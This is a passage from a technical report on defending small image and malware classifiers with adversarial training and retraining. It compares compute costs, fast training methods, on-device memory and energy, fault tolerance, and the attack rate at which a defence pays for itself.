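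Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of new images, and the maker then trains a second model adversarially on the old and new images together. Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
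|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With extra training images, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 7.9, or by 4.6 points compared with an ordinary network that also gets those images. The scores for plain adversarial training are identical to those of a model published by Madry and colleagues, so part of the gain may come from a different training set-up rather than the extra images.

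However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen the gap at first in two simple data models, and they work out whether and when it starts to shrink. This fits an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. It also supports Fink and colleagues' view that fine-tuning the CERN classifier worked as data augmentation.

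Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between accuracy and robustness persists even with unlimited data if the network can't represent a boundary that achieves both. They set this cause aside because large networks can fit even random labels. That reasoning doesn't apply to a 96 KB classifier, so extra data will probably recover less of the accuracy it loses.

### Counting gradient passes

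Ten-step PGD training runs each batch forward and backward through the network eleven times, compared with once for ordinary training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the whole run may take more than eleven times the compute, because the harder problem can require more epochs.

Counting passes slightly overstates the computation required, because an attack step doesn't calculate gradients for the weights. If a forward run takes 1 unit of computation, an ordinary training batch takes about 3 and an attack step about 2. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts 27 units for a batch of ten-step TRADES training, nine times the ordinary amount. By the same method, plain ten-step PGD takes 23 units, a little under eight times the ordinary amount. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) reports one measured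 case in which training took 56 minutes without attacks and 460 with them, 8.2 times as long.

The cost of retraining depends on how many rounds the maker runs and how large the store becomes. Assume that:

- every full training run lasts 100 epochs;
- each round attacks every original training input once, with ten-step PGD;
- the maker keeps all the attacked inputs and retrains from scratch on the originals and the whole store.

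Let one unit now be one gradient pass over the original training set. Ordinary training costs 100 units and adversarial training 1,100. One round of retraining costs 100 for the first model, 10 for the attack and 200 for training on twice as much data, 310 in all. The second round trains on three times the original data, the third on four times, and so on. After *R* rounds the total is

100 × (*R* + 1)(*R* + 2)/2 + 10*R*.

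The table compares this with two versions that use fewer resources. In one, the maker stores only the inputs that fool the model, assumed to be 20% in every round. In the other, the maker stores every input but continues training from the existing weights for ten epochs per round.

| Rounds | From scratch, everything stored | From scratch, 20% stored | Ten more epochs, everything stored |
|---|---|---|---|
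| 1 | 310 | 230 | 130 |
| 3 | 1,030 | 550 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,150 | 950 | 350 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 2,300 | 850 |
| 20 | 23,300 | 6,500 | 2,600 |

Iterated retraining starts to take more compute than adversarial training in the fourth round if the maker stores everything and retrains from scratch each time, in the sixth with the smaller store, and in the twelfth with short continued training. RAD took between 5 and 20 rounds in its tests, so a maker who wants its guarantee may well need more compute than adversarial training would take. Nearly all the extra compute goes to training on the growing store, since the attacks add only 10 units per round.

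Retraining has a larger time advantage over adversarial training when the attack is slow. Attacking 10,000 programs once with AIMED takes more than five days, so adversarial training that repeated the attack in each of 100 epochs would take about 520 days. Ten rounds of retraining would need 52 days of attacks. Retraining therefore keeps its advantage much longer for malware than for images.

### Faster adversarial training

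In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation adversarial training needs by using each backward pass to get both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input. They update the weights and the attack together and repeat this several times on the same batch, then reduce the number of epochs by the same factor. With eight repeats, they train for one-eighth as many epochs, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

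*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used a single attack step from a random start, which takes two passes per batch. It also applied general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, to all three methods. Both studies used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Study | Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
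|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Seven-step PGD | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | "Free", eight repeats | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | Seven-step PGD | 69 | 82.5% | 50.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | "Free", eight repeats | 21 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | Single step | 12 | 83.8% | 46.1% |

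The two studies used different networks and PGD tests, so only comparisons within each are fair. In the later study, by Wong and colleagues, single-step training was almost six times as fast as PGD training, but robust accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower. The general speed-ups may matter more than the choice of attack. With them, PGD training took 69 minutes, which Wong and colleagues compare with 4,966 minutes for earlier PGD training on another network.

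In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the "free" method took 33 minutes and reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 117 minutes and 50.5% for PGD with weight averaging. Its clean accuracy was also seven points lower. Some fast methods need more memory on the training machine. On Tiny-ImageNet, one used 21 GB, while PGD used less than 5 GB.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reuses earlier attacks by carrying each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next. This approach falls between retraining, which keeps stored examples unchanged, and PGD training, which starts every attack from scratch.

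These savings matter little for a microcontroller-sized classifier. If ordinary training takes ten minutes, ten-step PGD takes less than two hours.

### Engineering work

Fast methods can require extra time for tuning. *SORA* proposes a new single-step method and compares it with older ones on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using an 18-layer network. N-FGSM, which does well on CIFAR-10, reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for the new method. The researchers found no settings for the older methods that worked well on both data sets. Wong and colleagues' single-step method was also sensitive to its settings, and raising the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 cut its PGD accuracy from 46% to zero.

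Repeated runs also increase the total training time. A maker who tries three perturbation budgets and two network designs, with five random seeds each, has to train 30 models. If each run takes eleven times as long as an ordinary ten-minute run, training them all takes 55 hours on one machine. That is feasible, but someone still has to compare the 30 results.

Adversarial training needs an attack that runs inside the training loop, with gradients that pass through any signal preprocessing. Retraining can use an existing attack program without changing the training code, but the maker has to check the labels of the attacked inputs and record which model version each one came from. Testing the converted 8-bit file takes the same effort for both defences.

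### Memory, speed and faults on the device

Neither defence adds computation on the device if the network's architecture stays the same. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* reports that an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both took 4 seconds to classify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The paper's own defence, which transforms each input first, took 17 seconds. Adversarial training and retraining can add computation for classifiers that store prototypes, such as Fuzzy ARTMAP.

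If the maker chooses a wider network to gain robustness, the device needs more memory and energy. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic, and doubles the size of the intermediate results. A 96 KB model would grow to about 384 KB. If the original model took 50 milliseconds per picture on a chip drawing 50 milliwatts, the energy per classification would rise from 2.5 to about 10 millijoules, and a battery that powered little else would last about a quarter as long.

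Adversarial training may also make a network less tolerant of damaged hardware. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST. The adversarially trained version had five extra epochs on a mixture of clean images and 40-step PGD examples with a budget of 0.3. They simulated "stuck-at-zero" faults by setting randomly chosen weights to zero, and ran the whole experiment five times.

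| Weights stuck at zero | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 11.3% |

These figures are for the adversarially trained network without pruning. The ordinary network began to lose clean accuracy at a higher fault rate, and the difference between the two networks became noticeable above 20% faults. The paper plots the ordinary network's results but doesn't give exact values, so the size of the difference is uncertain. At 40% faults, the robust network's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points between runs, so it depended heavily on which weights failed.

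Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that faults distort more easily. Another possible reason is that it leaves fewer weights near zero, as Ye and colleagues found, so faults tend to remove larger weights. However, pruning removes the smallest weights, and the pruned networks were no more sensitive to faults, which is evidence against the second explanation.

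The simulated loss of fault tolerance is a weak reason to avoid adversarial training on an ordinary microcontroller. The simulation used a floating-point model and was meant for neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons in hardware. The effect appeared only when a large share of the weights had failed. A fault can also change an 8-bit weight to a large value instead of zero, but the study didn't test this. A maker whose device must survive radiation or ageing memory should run a fault test on the model with and without adversarial training.

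### When the defence begins to pay

Whether the gain in robustness justifies the cost depends on how often attacks happen. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, combine the two accuracies into one figure. If a share *ρ* of all inputs is attacked, a model classifies

(1 − *ρ*) × clean accuracy + *ρ* × robust accuracy

of them correctly. For Madry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network, whose clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, the defended version does better only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacked. Few devices face anything like that rate.

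But this calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Let an error on an attacked input cost *c* times as much as an error on a clean one. If the defence lowers clean accuracy by *a* and raises robust accuracy by *r*, it begins to pay when

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) > *a*/(*c* × *r*).

A hypothetical camera sensor checks whether a person is at a restricted door. The figures here are illustrative, not measured. Adversarial training lowers the sensor's clean accuracy from 92% to 88% (*a* = 4 points) and raises its robust accuracy from 5% to 45% (*r* = 40 points).

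| Cost of an attacked error, relative to a clean one | Attack rate at which the defence begins to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 inputs are attacked and the rest are clean. The undefended model misclassifies 7,992 clean inputs and 95 attacked ones, while the defended model misclassifies 11,988 and 55. The defence therefore adds 3,996 errors on clean inputs and prevents 40 on attacked ones. This reduces total harm if an error on an attacked input is 200 times as harmful as one on a clean input, because preventing 40 of them then offsets 8,000 errors on clean inputs, but not if it is only 50 times as harmful, because preventing them then offsets only 2,000.

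A defence that loses less clean accuracy can still be the worse choice. Suppose one round of retraining lowers the same sensor's clean accuracy by only 1 point but raises its robust accuracy under an adaptive attack by only 5 points. If one attacked error counts as much as 200 clean errors, retraining would add 999 clean errors and prevent 5 attacked ones, worth 1,000, so the maker would gain almost nothing. The result also depends on how the maker tests robustness. If the maker had measured a gain of 60 points on stored examples, the same calculation would have shown a large benefit that didn't exist.

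If a clean error costs one cent, adversarial training saves about $40 per 100,000 inputs in this example, before fixed costs. At that rate, $20,000 of engineering work would pay for itself after about 50 million inputs. A thousand sensors, each making 1,000 classifications a day, would reach that number in 50 days.

The attack rate is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it can change after release. Samsinger and colleagues point out that attackers who risk little and spend little will attack whenever they have some chance of success. A maker can therefore calculate the break-even rate first, then consider whether attacks could plausibly exceed it if someone published a working method.
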